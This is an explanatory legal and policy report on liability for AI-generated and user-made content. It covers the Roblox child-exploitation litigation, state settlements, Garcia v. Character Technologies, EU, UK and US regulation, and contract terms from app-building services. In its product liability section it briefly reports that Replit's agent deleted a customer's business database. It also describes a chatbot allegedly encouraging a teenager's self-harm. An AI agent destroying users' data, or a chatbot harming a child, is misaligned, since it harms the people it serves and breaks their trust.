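The families need to show that Roblox could have protected children earlier, but federal rules of evidence limit how they can use the age checks it introduced later. The rules generally stop plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove that a company was negligent or its product defective, because companies might otherwise avoid making improvements. Plaintiffs can use the improvement to show that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes that.

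The litigation began with 31 cases and 48 related ones, and has since more than doubled. Kherkher (2026), a lawyer whose firm represents families, cited the panel's count of 170 pending cases on July 1, and RDCY's *Roblox MDL*, a page by another plaintiffs' firm, gave 177 in September. Families have filed scores more in state courts. The counts reflect how many families and law firms consider the claims worth pursuing, not how many claims would succeed. Judge Seeborg has appointed a settlement master, Thomas Perrelli, to help the two sides negotiate, but they had not announced a general settlement by August.

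The MDL may reveal little about liability for a game's content. In June 2026 the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation refused to add the case of a mother who alleged that her daughter had seen material encouraging violence on Roblox and was pressured into suicide. According to the panel's *Order Denying Transfer*, including cases without sexual exploitation could have opened the MDL to anyone harmed by objectionable content on the platform. A parent whose child was hurt by something Build generated would probably have to sue outside the MDL.

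### The dispute over arbitration

Before a jury hears any of these claims, the courts must decide whether the families can sue at all. Roblox's terms require users to take disputes to arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the judge and jury. RDCY reported that the defendants' motion to compel arbitration in a set of test cases was due on September 22, 2026, with a hearing set for January 13, 2027. A ruling on Section 230 in the MDL therefore seems unlikely before next year.

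The families make two main arguments against arbitration. The first relies on a 2022 federal law that lets people who allege sexual assault or harassment refuse arbitration they agreed to in advance. Congress passed it mainly with workplaces in mind, so courts have to decide whether it covers a child whom a stranger exploited through a game. The second is that a child who taps "agree" has not made a binding contract, although Roblox can reply that a parent sometimes created the account.

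Roblox has lost early rulings in lawsuits over child sexual abuse. Romero and Kofsky's *Judge rules against online platform Roblox* (2025) reports that California state judge Nina Shapirshteyn refused to send one father's case to arbitration. The father had created a Roblox account for his 13-year-old son. A man then allegedly found the boy through a children's game and exploited him on Discord. By June 2026, several judges had ruled against Roblox and Discord, and both companies had appealed, according to Claims Journal's *Roblox Wants Deluge of Child Sex Abuse Cases Moved Out of Court* (2026).

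In October, Ninth Circuit judges hearing a separate case about gambling with Robux doubted that children had agreed to arbitrate. One asked whether the website owner who had appealed wanted 9-year-olds to testify about entering a contract, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Doubts Kids Agreed To Arb. Roblox Gambling Claims*. The judges' questions are only a hint of how they will rule.

An arbitrator's decision sets no precedent and usually stays private. If Roblox succeeded in moving most of these cases to arbitration, other parents would learn less about what the company knew, and courts might not decide for years how Section 230 applies to Roblox's design. Roblox calls its arbitration terms "consumer friendly and cost effective", and arbitration can be faster than a trial. Meta and Snap, which face similar claims, have chosen not to enforce their own arbitration clauses.

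### State lawsuits and settlements

States can sue under their own consumer protection laws, and they have not signed Roblox's terms. In a filing at the end of April 2026, Roblox disclosed lawsuits by seven states and settlement talks with others (Swift, 2026, *Roblox feels regulatory pain in its pocketbook as age-gating slows growth*). Kherkher lists the seven as Florida, Iowa, Kentucky, Louisiana, Nebraska, Tennessee and Texas. The Nebraska Attorney General's office alleged in its complaint that Roblox's recent safety changes were "far too little and far too late".

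Los Angeles County sued Roblox in February, alleging public nuisance and false advertising in the County Counsel's *Complaint for Public Nuisance*. Roblox asked a judge to dismiss the case or at least remove some allegations on free speech grounds, as Law360's *Roblox Struggles To Shake LA County Public Nuisance Suit* reported. The county had survived two challenges by September 1, according to *LACo Avoids 2 Challenges Against Roblox Over Child Exploitation Claims* (2026).

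Three other states, Nevada, Alabama and West Virginia, settled with Roblox in April for a total of $35.8 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Roblox Settles With Three States For $35.8 Million Over Child Safety* (2026). At least three more states settled later.

| State | Payments | Extra payment if Roblox breaks the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | $10 million, plus $1 million for a safety campaign and $1.5 million for a police liaison | No fixed sum announced |
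| Alabama | Up to $12.2 million | Up to $5 million |
| West Virginia | $11.08 million | No fixed sum announced |
| Mississippi | $14 million | No fixed sum announced |
| South Dakota | Up to $8.6 million, plus up to $1 million for a campaign | Up to $5.4 million |
| Kansas | $9.8 million, plus $500,000 for a campaign | $10 million |

The six add up to about $70 million, roughly 4% of what players spent on Roblox in the third quarter of 2026. Roblox can also spread many of the payments over several years. The money therefore probably matters less to the company than the safety measures.

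Nevada's agreement with Roblox is one of the strictest. The Nevada Attorney General's *Consent Judgment* (2026) turns several of Roblox's existing protections into legal duties, including age checks for chat, limits on chat between adults and under-16s, and monitoring for accounts with the wrong age. Roblox must also make publishing harder, for example by verifying creators' identities. An independent assessor will check compliance, and an executive must certify it each year under penalty of perjury. The terms last six years.

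The Alabama Attorney General's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) has many of the same chat rules and lasts four years. It also requires Roblox to limit under-16s to filtered games unless a parent consents, and to act against creators who misdescribe their games. Its definition of content includes anything users "generate through" the platform, so games made with Build appear to be subject to the same duties as other games. That definition doesn't make them someone else's content under Section 230, because a contract between Roblox and one state cannot determine what a federal statute means.

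Roblox would owe Alabama an extra $5 million for a first serious breach in the first year but only $1 million in the fourth, so the payment becomes a weaker deterrent over time. The South Dakota Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* has a similar schedule and makes clear that Roblox would pay only once. The states can still go to court over later breaches. All three agreements require Roblox to match better protections that it gives other states in comparable settlements, so a strict term in one state can extend to others.

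West Virginia settled with Roblox before filing a lawsuit, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting. West Virginia Attorney General's *West Virginia Reaches $11 Million Settlement with Roblox* lists age checks and default content limits like those in the other states, and $2.4 million for an internet safety specialist. KFBK News Radio's *Mississippi AG Settles With Roblox for $14 Million* (2026) reported $5 million in penalties and $9 million for education. Kansas also secured limits on Robux transfers, according to KSL's *Roblox to pay Kansas AG's office $10M*.

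None of this establishes that Roblox broke the law. The company denied wrongdoing in both the Nevada and Alabama agreements. West Virginia's attorney general said an investigation had "found" serious failures, but that is the conclusion of one side's lawyers, not a court. Roblox acknowledged in Nevada that it had made many of its safety changes over the previous year as a direct result of talks with the state, which is good evidence that legal pressure changed the platform even without a ruling. The Alabama agreement leaves families free to bring their own claims.

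### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The court case closest to the questions that AI creation raises is about Character.AI, a service for user-made chatbots. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the service, some based on *Game of Thrones*. Garcia sued the service's owner, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, in federal court in Florida.

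Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked for a dismissal. It argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's replies, and that its users had a right to receive them. Judge Anne Conway accepted in May 2025 that the company could raise its users' rights, but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the replies were speech. The defendants had not explained, Conway wrote, "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model that writes the replies.)

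Conway also allowed the product liability claims to continue, insofar as they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas its characters expressed. Garcia had alleged, for example, that the app did not properly check users' ages. This distinction resembles the one in *Lemmon*, but it is harder to apply when a model writes the harmful words. If a character encourages a child to hurt himself, the words express an idea, but they may also result from how the company trained and tested its model.

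The claim against Google treated it as a component supplier, which can be liable if it takes a substantial role in fitting its part into a product's design and this makes the product defective. Garcia alleged that the founders had developed the underlying technology while working at Google, and that Google later supplied computing infrastructure. Conway let this claim continue, along with a claim that Google had knowingly assisted the alleged wrongdoing. The component supplier theory would be harder to use against a model developer that sells the same access to thousands of app builders, because such a developer plays a much smaller part in each product.

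Conway ruled at the pleading stage, before anyone had tested the evidence, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's facts are true and asks whether the law would then allow a claim. Conway did not find that the chatbot caused the boy's death, that the app was defective or that Google had helped to make it so. The judge could also have returned to the speech question later. Other courts may find the reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it, whereas *Lemmon*, which also came at the pleading stage, binds federal trial courts across the Ninth Circuit.

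Surviving this stage still has large practical effects, because the plaintiff can then demand internal documents and question executives, and the defendant faces the cost and publicity of a trial. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The settlement came before any jury verdict or appeal on the questions Conway left open.

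Character Technologies had already changed its service. In late 2024 it introduced a separate model for minors and notices about time spent in the app. In October 2025 it announced that it would start checking ages and would end open-ended chat for under-18s the following month, after a temporary limit of two hours a day. Roblox similarly reserves extended AI conversations for adults. Both companies decided without a final judgment that long conversations between children and AI characters were too risky.

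### How far immunity should reach

The strongest argument for broad immunity is that it protects small services and unusual games. Suppose a volunteer-run site earns $5 from hosting a game that has a 1% chance of causing a lawsuit, and the lawsuit would cost $10,000 to defend. The expected cost is $100, so it makes sense for the site to remove the game. If it removed every such game, 99 of every 100 removed would never have caused a lawsuit. Games about controversial subjects and games by unknown children would probably be among the first removed, while Roblox could afford the lawyers and keep its catalogue.

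A site pays for its defence even when it wins in court. Section 230 lowers that cost by letting a judge end the case early. A broad exception for design claims could undo much of that benefit, since a lawyer can describe almost any complaint about content as a failure to design a better filter.

The case for design liability is strongest where the platform could prevent the harm cheaply and nobody else could. American courts have sometimes used a negligence formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, under which a company is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Suppose a safe database rule costs an app builder $1 per app, 5% of apps would leak without it, and an average leak does $1,000 of harm. Then P × L is $50, far more than the $1 cost, so leaving out the rule is careless. The hairdresser can't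 make this calculation without knowing that the rule exists.

Immunity from such claims would leave the losses with the customers whose numbers leaked. It would do little to protect free expression, because the rule doesn't restrict what anyone can say.

A reasonable rule would allow design claims only when the company could have fixed the problem without judging what its users said or made. That rule would allow claims over Snap's speed filter or an app that is public by default, but not over a missed insult in a chat message. Age-based chat limits are harder to classify. They require no judgement about any particular message, but the Ninth Circuit treated a similar duty in *Grindr* as part of publishing.

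This limit would also suit small services fairly well, because a volunteer who only stores finished games makes few design choices that could hurt anyone. A company whose AI writes the games makes many such choices, including some that the creator never sees.

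## What statutes and regulators require

Statutes can require companies to take precautions before anyone is hurt, whereas lawsuits determine who pays afterward. Several statutes now apply to Roblox, app builders or the models they use. Legislators wrote most of them before prompt-based creation was common, so a company's duties often depend on how an older definition applies to a new product.

The EU postponed part of its AI Act in July 2026, and a federal judge blocked a Texas law days before it was due to take effect. For the US state laws, the table gives the dates the legislatures originally set.

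| Law | Main duty | Who carries it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, summarise its training data | Model developer | August 2, 2025; fines possible from August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | Manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight | Provider of the system, or whoever turns it to a high-risk use | December 2, 2027 (was August 2, 2026) |
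| EU Digital Services Act | Handle reports and appeals, protect minors | Hosts and online platforms | February 17, 2024; extra duties for Roblox by January 2027 |
| UK Online Safety Act | Assess and reduce risks from illegal content and content harmful to children | Services where users share content | March 2025 for illegal content; July 2025 for children |
| Australian Online Safety Act | Prevent unwanted adult contact, make children's accounts private | Roblox and similar services | Roblox's undertaking: August 2026, with three months to comply |
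| US children's privacy rule (COPPA), amended | Get a parent's consent before collecting data from under-13s | Operators of commercial sites and apps | June 23, 2025; full compliance by April 22, 2026 |
| US state app-store laws | Check ages, get a parent's consent, pass age groups to apps | App stores and app developers | Texas: January 1, 2026 (blocked in December 2025); California: January 1, 2027 |
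| US state companion-chatbot laws | Disclose that the chatbot is an AI, respond to talk of suicide | Whoever offers the chatbot | New York: November 5, 2025; California: January 1, 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensate people injured by a defective product | Manufacturers, including software makers | Products placed on the market after December 8, 2026 |

### Model developers

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Their developers must keep technical documentation, explain the models' abilities and limits to companies that build on them, and have a policy for obeying copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

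These duties do little to protect an individual visitor. A developer could meet all of them and still offer a model that builds a fake bank page. The documentation may help Lovable choose a safer model, but Roblox could get less of it for Build, because the Act exempts the developers of most free, open-source models from providing it.

Roblox could take on a model developer's duties by modifying someone else's model heavily enough. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs.

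Article 25 of the Act can shift a provider's duties to someone further along the supply chain, but only for high-risk systems. It applies to anyone who puts their own name on such a system, substantially modifies it, or repurposes an ordinary AI system for a high-risk use. A hairdresser who asks an app builder for a tool that uses a model to rank job applicants would probably become the provider of a high-risk system, responsible for its documentation and risk management.

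The original provider would then have to supply information and technical help, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. An app builder might rule them out with a sentence in its terms, leaving the duties with the person least able to carry them out. The EU has time to fix this because the July 2026 regulation described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* postponed the high-risk rules.

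The ordinary booking app is outside Article 25 because the finished app contains no AI, even though a model wrote its code. The forest game also contains no AI unless it has the talking owl, in which case the owl's provider must make sure players know they are talking to an AI. Companies whose systems generate text, images, sound or video must also mark the output as artificial. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, systems on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to comply.

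Two new bans that took effect on the same day cover AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The UK has created similar offences. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that they apply to individuals as well as companies, so a creator who uses AI to build an app for this purpose could face prosecution along with the business that hosts it.

### Platforms: reports, appeals and ranking

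Under the EU's Digital Services Act, any company that hosts content for others, including Lovable and Replit, must let people report illegal material and must give the creator reasons if it removes something. A host that also spreads users' content to the public counts as an "online platform". It must also offer a free appeal for at least six months after a decision and protect the privacy and safety of minors. The smallest companies are exempt from most of these additional duties.

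Roblox is clearly an online platform, so creators in the EU might challenge its practice of closing servers without offering an appeal. They could argue that each closure restricts access to their game. Roblox could reply that the game stays online and players can join another server.

App builders are harder to classify. Under the Act, a web host that only supplies the infrastructure behind other people's sites is not an online platform. Lovable does more than that when it showcases projects publicly, but it may not when it hosts the hairdresser's booking page.

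Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU face stricter rules. Roblox has passed that number, and the European Commission has designated it a "very large online platform" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). By January 2027, according to the Commission, Roblox must assess and reduce the risks its service and algorithms pose to minors and to users' well-being. The assessment should cover its recommendations, which rank games by playtime and spending without measuring harm. This is one of the few legal duties anywhere that applies to ranking as well as to individual games.

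The maximum fine is 6% of annual global sales (The Straits Times, *ChatGPT, Roblox to fall under strictest EU rules for platforms*, 2026). If Roblox's annual sales were four times what players spent in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum would be about $400 million. That would be nearly six times what six US states obtained in their settlements.

The Dutch regulator has been investigating Roblox under the Act since January 2026 to determine whether the company's protections for minors are adequate (Golunova, 2026, *The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets launches an investigation into Roblox*).

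### Platforms: contact between adults and children

Australia has gone furthest in telling Roblox what to change. Its online safety regulator, eSafety, tested the platform in early 2026, after Roblox introduced age checks for chat, and found that adults could still send connection requests to young children without a parent's consent. Adults and children could also reply to each other's posts on forums outside games, and anyone on Roblox could see a child's profile and list of connections.

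When a 10-year-old makes a Build game, the chat limits stop older players of the game from messaging the child, but a connection request or a forum reply would have let those players get around the limits.

In August 2026, Roblox signed an undertaking that eSafety can enforce in court. It promised to stop adults from contacting children they don't know unless a parent consents, make children's accounts private by default, and tell users what happened to their complaints. It must also hire an outside auditor to assess its safety measures, including age estimation. eSafety had never required such an audit before. An auditor with access to Roblox's data could measure how often adults obtain accounts classified as children's, which outside testers have not been able to do.

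Roblox maintained that it was already meeting its legal obligations. In The Straits Times' *Australia secures court-enforceable child safety undertaking from Roblox* (2026), a spokesperson said the company had delivered on its commitments of the previous 12 months. That is hard to reconcile with eSafety's findings, although Roblox and eSafety may have disagreed about what those commitments covered.

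The UK government plans to make games restrict contact between strangers and under-16s from spring 2027, and turn such contact off by default for 16- and 17-year-olds, according to *Fact sheet* (2026), a guide from DCMS, the department responsible for online safety. Roblox's current chat limits let a 12-year-old talk to strangers aged up to 15, and a 16-year-old talk to some adult strangers. Roblox would have to change the setting for 16-year-olds in the UK, and the one for 12-year-olds as well if the final rules count other children as strangers.

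Roblox will probably be exempt from the UK's planned ban on social media for under-16s because the ban follows Australia's model. Australia's regulator exempted Roblox, according to SBS's *Roblox to introduce age-guessing tech ahead of Australia's youth social media ban*.

### Platforms: user-made chatbots

The UK's Online Safety Act applies to services where one user can encounter what another has shared, whether a person or a model produced it. Ofcom explained in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) that the Act covers services that let users create chatbots and make them available to others. The regulator treats everything these chatbots write as user-generated content.

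Under Ofcom's interpretation, a company still has duties over a harmful reply that no human wrote. It must assess the risk of such replies, take proportionate steps to reduce it, and let people report them easily. This interpretation does not affect Section 230 in the US, where a platform is usually better protected if the content counts as a user's.

American states have regulated chatbots according to what the chatbots do. New York and California both require operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. If the operator knows a user is a minor, California also requires a reminder to take a break at least every three hours. California also lets injured users sue.

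California's law exempts video game characters that can discuss only the game and cannot talk about subjects such as mental health or self-harm. The forest game's owl would be exempt if it only gave directions. If it could chat about a bad day at school, it would lose the exemption, but the law would cover it only if it could also sustain something like a relationship with the player. Roblox has a similar rule against AI characters that remember children.

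### Children's data and app stores

COPPA, the US children's privacy rule, covers commercial services that are directed at children under 13 or whose operators know they are collecting these children's data. It can apply to a creator as well as a platform. The hairdresser, for example, would need a parent's consent before collecting a child's name and email address through a free colouring app built to entertain young customers and advertise the salon.

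The amended rule requires operators to get separate consent before disclosing a child's data to others, unless the service needs the disclosure to work. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the rule, does not count AI training as such a need. The commission also added fingerprints, face templates and similar identifiers to the data the rule protects. This could have discouraged age checks by face scan, so in February 2026 the commission said it would not take action against many services that collected data only to check ages, provided they met conditions such as deleting it promptly.

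Utah, Texas, Louisiana and California passed laws in 2025 that move part of the age check to app stores or phone operating systems. The Texas law requires a store to verify a user's age and get a parent's approval for each download by a minor. Apps then receive the user's age group. A judge blocked the law on free speech grounds in December 2025, and Texas appealed.

These laws would matter more to Roblox creators if Roblox let them distribute their games as standalone apps, because a creator could then have a developer's duties. The laws don't apply to most apps made with Lovable or Replit, because people open those apps in a web browser.

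### When software counts as a defective product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products even if the manufacturers were not careless. It expressly covers software, whether downloaded or used online. The original text applied to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date to December 8.

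An EU directive works through national laws, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives December 9, 2026 as the deadline for countries to pass them. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company and has to rely on the country's older law.

If an app built by prompting an AI calculates doses of children's medicine but treats pounds as kilograms, a child who weighs 44 pounds (20 kilograms) would get a dose meant for someone weighing 44 kilograms. The app is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. A notice telling parents to check every dose would not be enough to make it safe.

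The family would have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. If they have a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to hand over evidence, which could include the saved prompts and earlier versions of the code. The court must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. It must also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that a defect is likely. The defendant can rebut either presumption.

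The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data files. A leak alone is not enough, so the hairdresser's customers would need to use data protection law. Data used for professional purposes is also excluded, which would rule out a claim like Jason Lemkin's for the business database that Replit's agent deleted. Under the directive's preamble, information is not a product, so an offensive picture in the forest game would not be covered, but code that made the screen flash and caused a seizure might be.

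A component's manufacturer can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product. If the medicine app sends each question to a model and shows the model's answer, the model looks like a component, and its developer could be liable if it is defective. The developer would have a defence if the fault lay in the app's design or in the instructions the app's maker gave. If the model only wrote the app's code months earlier, it is more like a machine in the factory than a part of the product, so the component rule seems a poor fit.

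Manufacturers usually escape liability for defects that arise after a product's release, but not if the defect comes from an update under their control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. An app builder that hosts an app can normally change it, so this exception could apply to the builder for years. A change that alters an app's purpose and creates a new danger can also legally make it a new product. An app released in October 2026 that gained a dose calculator in January 2027 could therefore come under the new rules.

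### Who is the manufacturer of a prompted app?

A hobbyist with no coding experience can still be a manufacturer. The definition includes anyone who develops a product or "has a product designed or manufactured", and typing a request into an app builder fits the second description quite well. But a manufacturer is liable only if it supplied the product in the course of a commercial activity. A father who makes a dose calculator for his family and shares it with a few friends would probably be exempt.

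A free app is not necessarily exempt. The hairdresser's booking app, for example, is part of a business. A hobbyist who sells subscriptions or runs advertisements would also struggle to claim that the activity was not commercial. The directive sets no income threshold, so it is unclear whether a 15-year-old who earns a few Robux from a game is exempt. A separate exemption covers free and open-source software supplied outside commerce. The preamble treats supplying such software in exchange for personal data as commercial, unless the data is used only to improve the software's security or compatibility.

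The argument for treating the app builder as a manufacturer seems stronger. Its system writes the code, chooses the database and runs the result, all as part of its business. It may also be a manufacturer if it presents itself as the maker by putting its name on a product. Free Lovable sites carry a Lovable badge, although the company could argue that the badge only identifies the tool used to build them.

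The app builder's best reply is that it sold the creator a tool and the creator supplied the app. This argument would be stronger if the creator had specified how to calculate the doses than if they had only asked for "a medicine app". It would also be stronger if the creator had moved the code to another host and changed it, because the app builder could no longer repair it. Roblox would find the argument harder to make about Build, because Build's games run only on Roblox's engine.

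If the creator and the app builder are both manufacturers, the injured family can recover the full amount from either. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit an injured person's rights under the directive, although Lovable has argued that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. If the creator is an exempt hobbyist, the app builder may be the only party the family can sue. No court has yet decided either question.

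### An app behind a private link

Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot is outside the Online Safety Act if people can interact only with it and not with other users, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. Suppose a 17-year-old uses an AI app builder to make a chatbot that plays a supportive older friend, then moves the code to an ordinary web host and sends the link to 30 classmates, who each talk to the chatbot alone. This chatbot could meet all three conditions. If the teenager had published the same character in a chatbot library, the library's owner would have had to assess and reduce the risks.

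The answer is less certain if the chatbot stays on the app builder's own servers. The app builder might then be a service where users encounter things other users have made, but Ofcom's letter discusses chatbot libraries and does not mention app builders.

EU law has a narrower gap. The web host must accept reports of illegal content no matter how few people have the link. But the duty to protect minors applies only to platforms that spread content to the public, and sharing it with 30 chosen classmates probably doesn't count.

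In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, the UK government described the Act's application to generative AI as "uneven" and introduced a power to extend it (Hanson and Levitt, 2026). DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) opened a consultation, running until January 26, 2027, on using that power. It noted that Ofcom could investigate X over sexualised images made with Grok, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

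The proposals concern illegal content, which includes encouraging suicide, so they might not cover a chatbot that praised a child for skipping meals. Even a broad extension to AI services could fail to cover an app that runs on fixed code. For example, a calorie counter built by prompting an AI might set a 12-year-old a target of 500 calories a day, but it would produce no AI content while the child used it and would contain nothing shared by other users. If a child in the EU became ill after using it, the family could try to claim under the Product Liability Directive, but only against someone who had supplied the app commercially.

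## Dividing responsibility between model developer, platform and creator

Companies that offer AI creation tools already assign most of the responsibility to the creator in their contracts. This is partly reasonable, since the creator decides what to make and usually owns the result. But it means that some creators accept responsibility for code they cannot read.

### What creators agree to

Roblox does not punish users under its safety rules when its own AI tools turn an innocent prompt into something forbidden, but it holds creators responsible for outside models they connect. Its terms of use are much harsher. The version that took effect in April 2026, archived by the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, makes users responsible for every prompt they submit and for how they use the results. Anyone who publishes content also promises that it "will not cause injury to any person or entity",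 which neither a 10-year-old nor a professional studio could guarantee.

The safety rule determines whether Roblox penalises an account, while the terms affect who pays if someone brings a claim. A child could therefore break the terms and still keep their account. The examples in the safety rule are tools that games use during play, so it is unclear whether the rule would protect a child who published a forbidden scene made with Build.

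Other companies' contracts follow a similar pattern. Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2026) make the creator "solely responsible" for reviewing what the AI writes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Sites Terms* (2026), which cover a feature that builds and hosts websites from prompts, make the creator "solely responsible" for the whole site, including anything visitors post there. Anthropic has separate contracts for consumers (*Consumer Terms of Service*, 2025) and businesses (*Commercial Terms of Service*), as does Replit. The details of Replit's terms below come from the commercial agreement that Replit (2026) updated in February and from machine-written summaries of its consumer terms in ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) and *Provision record*.

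The main difference between these contracts is in their indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses if an outsider brings a claim.

| Contract | Who owns the output | Who covers claims by outsiders | Minimum age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable | Creator | Creator, for claims about misuse, broken laws or the creator's content | 18, or younger with a parent's permission |
| Replit, consumers | Creator | Creator, for claims that arise from using the service | 13, with a parent's consent under 18 |
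| Replit, businesses | Customer | Replit for intellectual property; customer if its use breaks the law or harms someone | Not a consumer product |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Sites | Creator | Creator, including for claims by visitors | 13, or 16 in the EU |
| Anthropic, consumers | User | User, including for products they build | 18, or higher where local law requires |
| Anthropic, businesses | Customer | Anthropic for intellectual property; customer for its inputs and for breaking Anthropic's rules | Not a consumer product |

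None of the consumer contracts promises that the output will be safe or correct. Replit gives its business customers a limited warranty that the platform will work as its documentation describes, but this is little assurance that a particular app protects its users' data.

Consumers also agree to cover more than businesses do in some cases. Someone who builds an app with Anthropic's consumer product agrees to cover Anthropic's losses from claims about that app. A company that builds on the same models under the commercial terms makes a narrower promise and gets protection against copyright claims in return. The difference is probably because businesses have lawyers and can negotiate, but it leaves consumers with the broader obligation even though they are less able to pay.

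Model developers can accept some responsibility for what their models produce, since they are willing to cover copyright claims and must have some idea of what that will cost. But this protection may cover less than it appears to, because Anthropic excludes claims that arise from combining its output with other companies' technology, as nearly every finished app does. OpenAI has a similar exclusion. It also withdraws protection from customers who disable or ignore its safety features, according to its *Service terms* (2026). A developer could cover injury claims on the same condition, which would give app builders a financial reason to leave those features on.

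Under OpenAI's terms for websites built by prompting, a site must not "pose a security vulnerability" to its visitors. If ChatGPT leaves out an access rule, even a creator who has never heard of access rules has broken the contract. OpenAI is both the model developer and the platform here, so it is probably the only other party that could have noticed the omission.

Replit is more open than most platforms about how it divides responsibility. It publishes a table of about 40 tasks, in which Replit is responsible for generating the code, running the servers and keeping backups. The creator is responsible for checking that the code is correct and secure, controlling who can see what, and testing whether an attacker could break in. Replit advises creators to read what its agent wrote, "especially around authentication". That is good advice for programmers, but creators who can't read code could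 instead follow Replit's advice to tell the agent who should have access to each part of the app.

Companies' terms for children vary widely. Replit accepted only adults until August 2026, while Lovable sets no minimum age for children who have a parent's permission. OpenAI lets a 13-year-old build a site but bans sites aimed at children under 13, which would rule out the salon's colouring app. Young creators may also struggle to find out what they have agreed to. *Moderation at the Crossroads*, from the UChicago Data Science Institute, describes a study of 14 generative AI tools. The study found that guidance for users was often scattered across terms, FAQs and support pages.

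### People who never accepted the terms

Lovable caps its liability to a customer at the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the hairdresser pays $25 a month, the cap is $300. Anna, whose phone number leaked from the booking app, never agreed to that cap because she has no contract with Lovable. If the law gives her a claim against Lovable, the hairdresser's contract cannot take it away.

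After Anna has won, Lovable could use the indemnity in its contract to ask the hairdresser for reimbursement, on the grounds that the claim arose from the hairdresser's content. Lovable's definition of customers' data includes the apps they make, even though Lovable's AI wrote them. The indemnity could therefore shift the final cost to the hairdresser, but Lovable can recover only as much as the hairdresser can pay.

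A similar question arises between an app builder and the developer of its model. Suppose an app builder uses Anthropic's model on the standard commercial terms, and the model writes an app that leaks data. Anthropic promises to indemnify the app builder only for intellectual property claims, while the app builder promises to indemnify Anthropic for claims over its inputs and any breach of Anthropic's rules. Neither promise clearly applies when an innocent request produces insecure code, so the app builder would probably have to pay whatever it owed Anna without reimbursement from Anthropic.

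### Who should carry a duty

If the contracts don't settle who should be responsible to outsiders, it helps to ask who could foresee the harm, who could prevent it most cheaply, who gains from the activity and who could pay for the harm.

The model developer, platform and creator can each foresee different problems. The model developer can measure how often its model omits an access rule, but it doesn't know which apps will hold phone numbers. A hairdresser who creates an app that stores phone numbers knows that they are private but not that an access rule is missing. The platform can know both, because it sees the request, the code and the database.

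The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place the cost of accidents on whoever could avoid them most cheaply, even if someone else caused the harm more directly. *Who Moderates the Moderators* points out that ordinary law sometimes holds intermediaries accountable on these grounds, and describes Section 230's near-complete immunity as a departure from that practice. Courts have used similar reasoning about online shops. In 2021, a California court held Amazon liable for a defective hoverboard that another company had sold and shipped, partly because Amazon was well placed to reduce accidents cheaply. A federal appeals court had taken a different view of Amazon's role two years earlier.

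Who gains from an app is a better guide to who should pay for harm that remains after everyone has been careful than to who should prevent harm, since a company can profit from an app without being able to fix it. Lovable charges for each AI action even when the result is faulty, and it may train models on customers' apps unless they object. It seems fair for Lovable to cover some of the cost of faulty apps from that income.

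People who cannot pay for the harm they cause also tend to take too little care and do too many risky things, because someone else bears part of the loss. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 analysis. Many prompted apps are made by people in this position.

### When creators cannot pay

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) uses a mathematical model to work out when a platform should pay for harm caused by the businesses on it. Spier (2023) gave the easy case in a conference talk: "If firms have deep pockets then just hold the firms liable." Harmful businesses will then stay away because they would lose money. If the businesses can't pay, the platform may have too little reason to remove them, since it collects their fees while users bear the harm.

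The model also shows that full liability can lead a platform to spend too much on finding harmful apps. Suppose a harmful app is worth $30 to its creator, who pays the platform $10 to host it and has no assets. The app does $50 of expected harm to visitors, so removing it would produce a net benefit of $20 (50 − 30). A platform with no liability would lose $10 by removing the app, so it would not look for such apps. A platform liable for all the harm would gain $40 (50 − 10), and might spend almost that much to find an app whose removal is worth only $20, because it ignores the $20 that the creator would lose.

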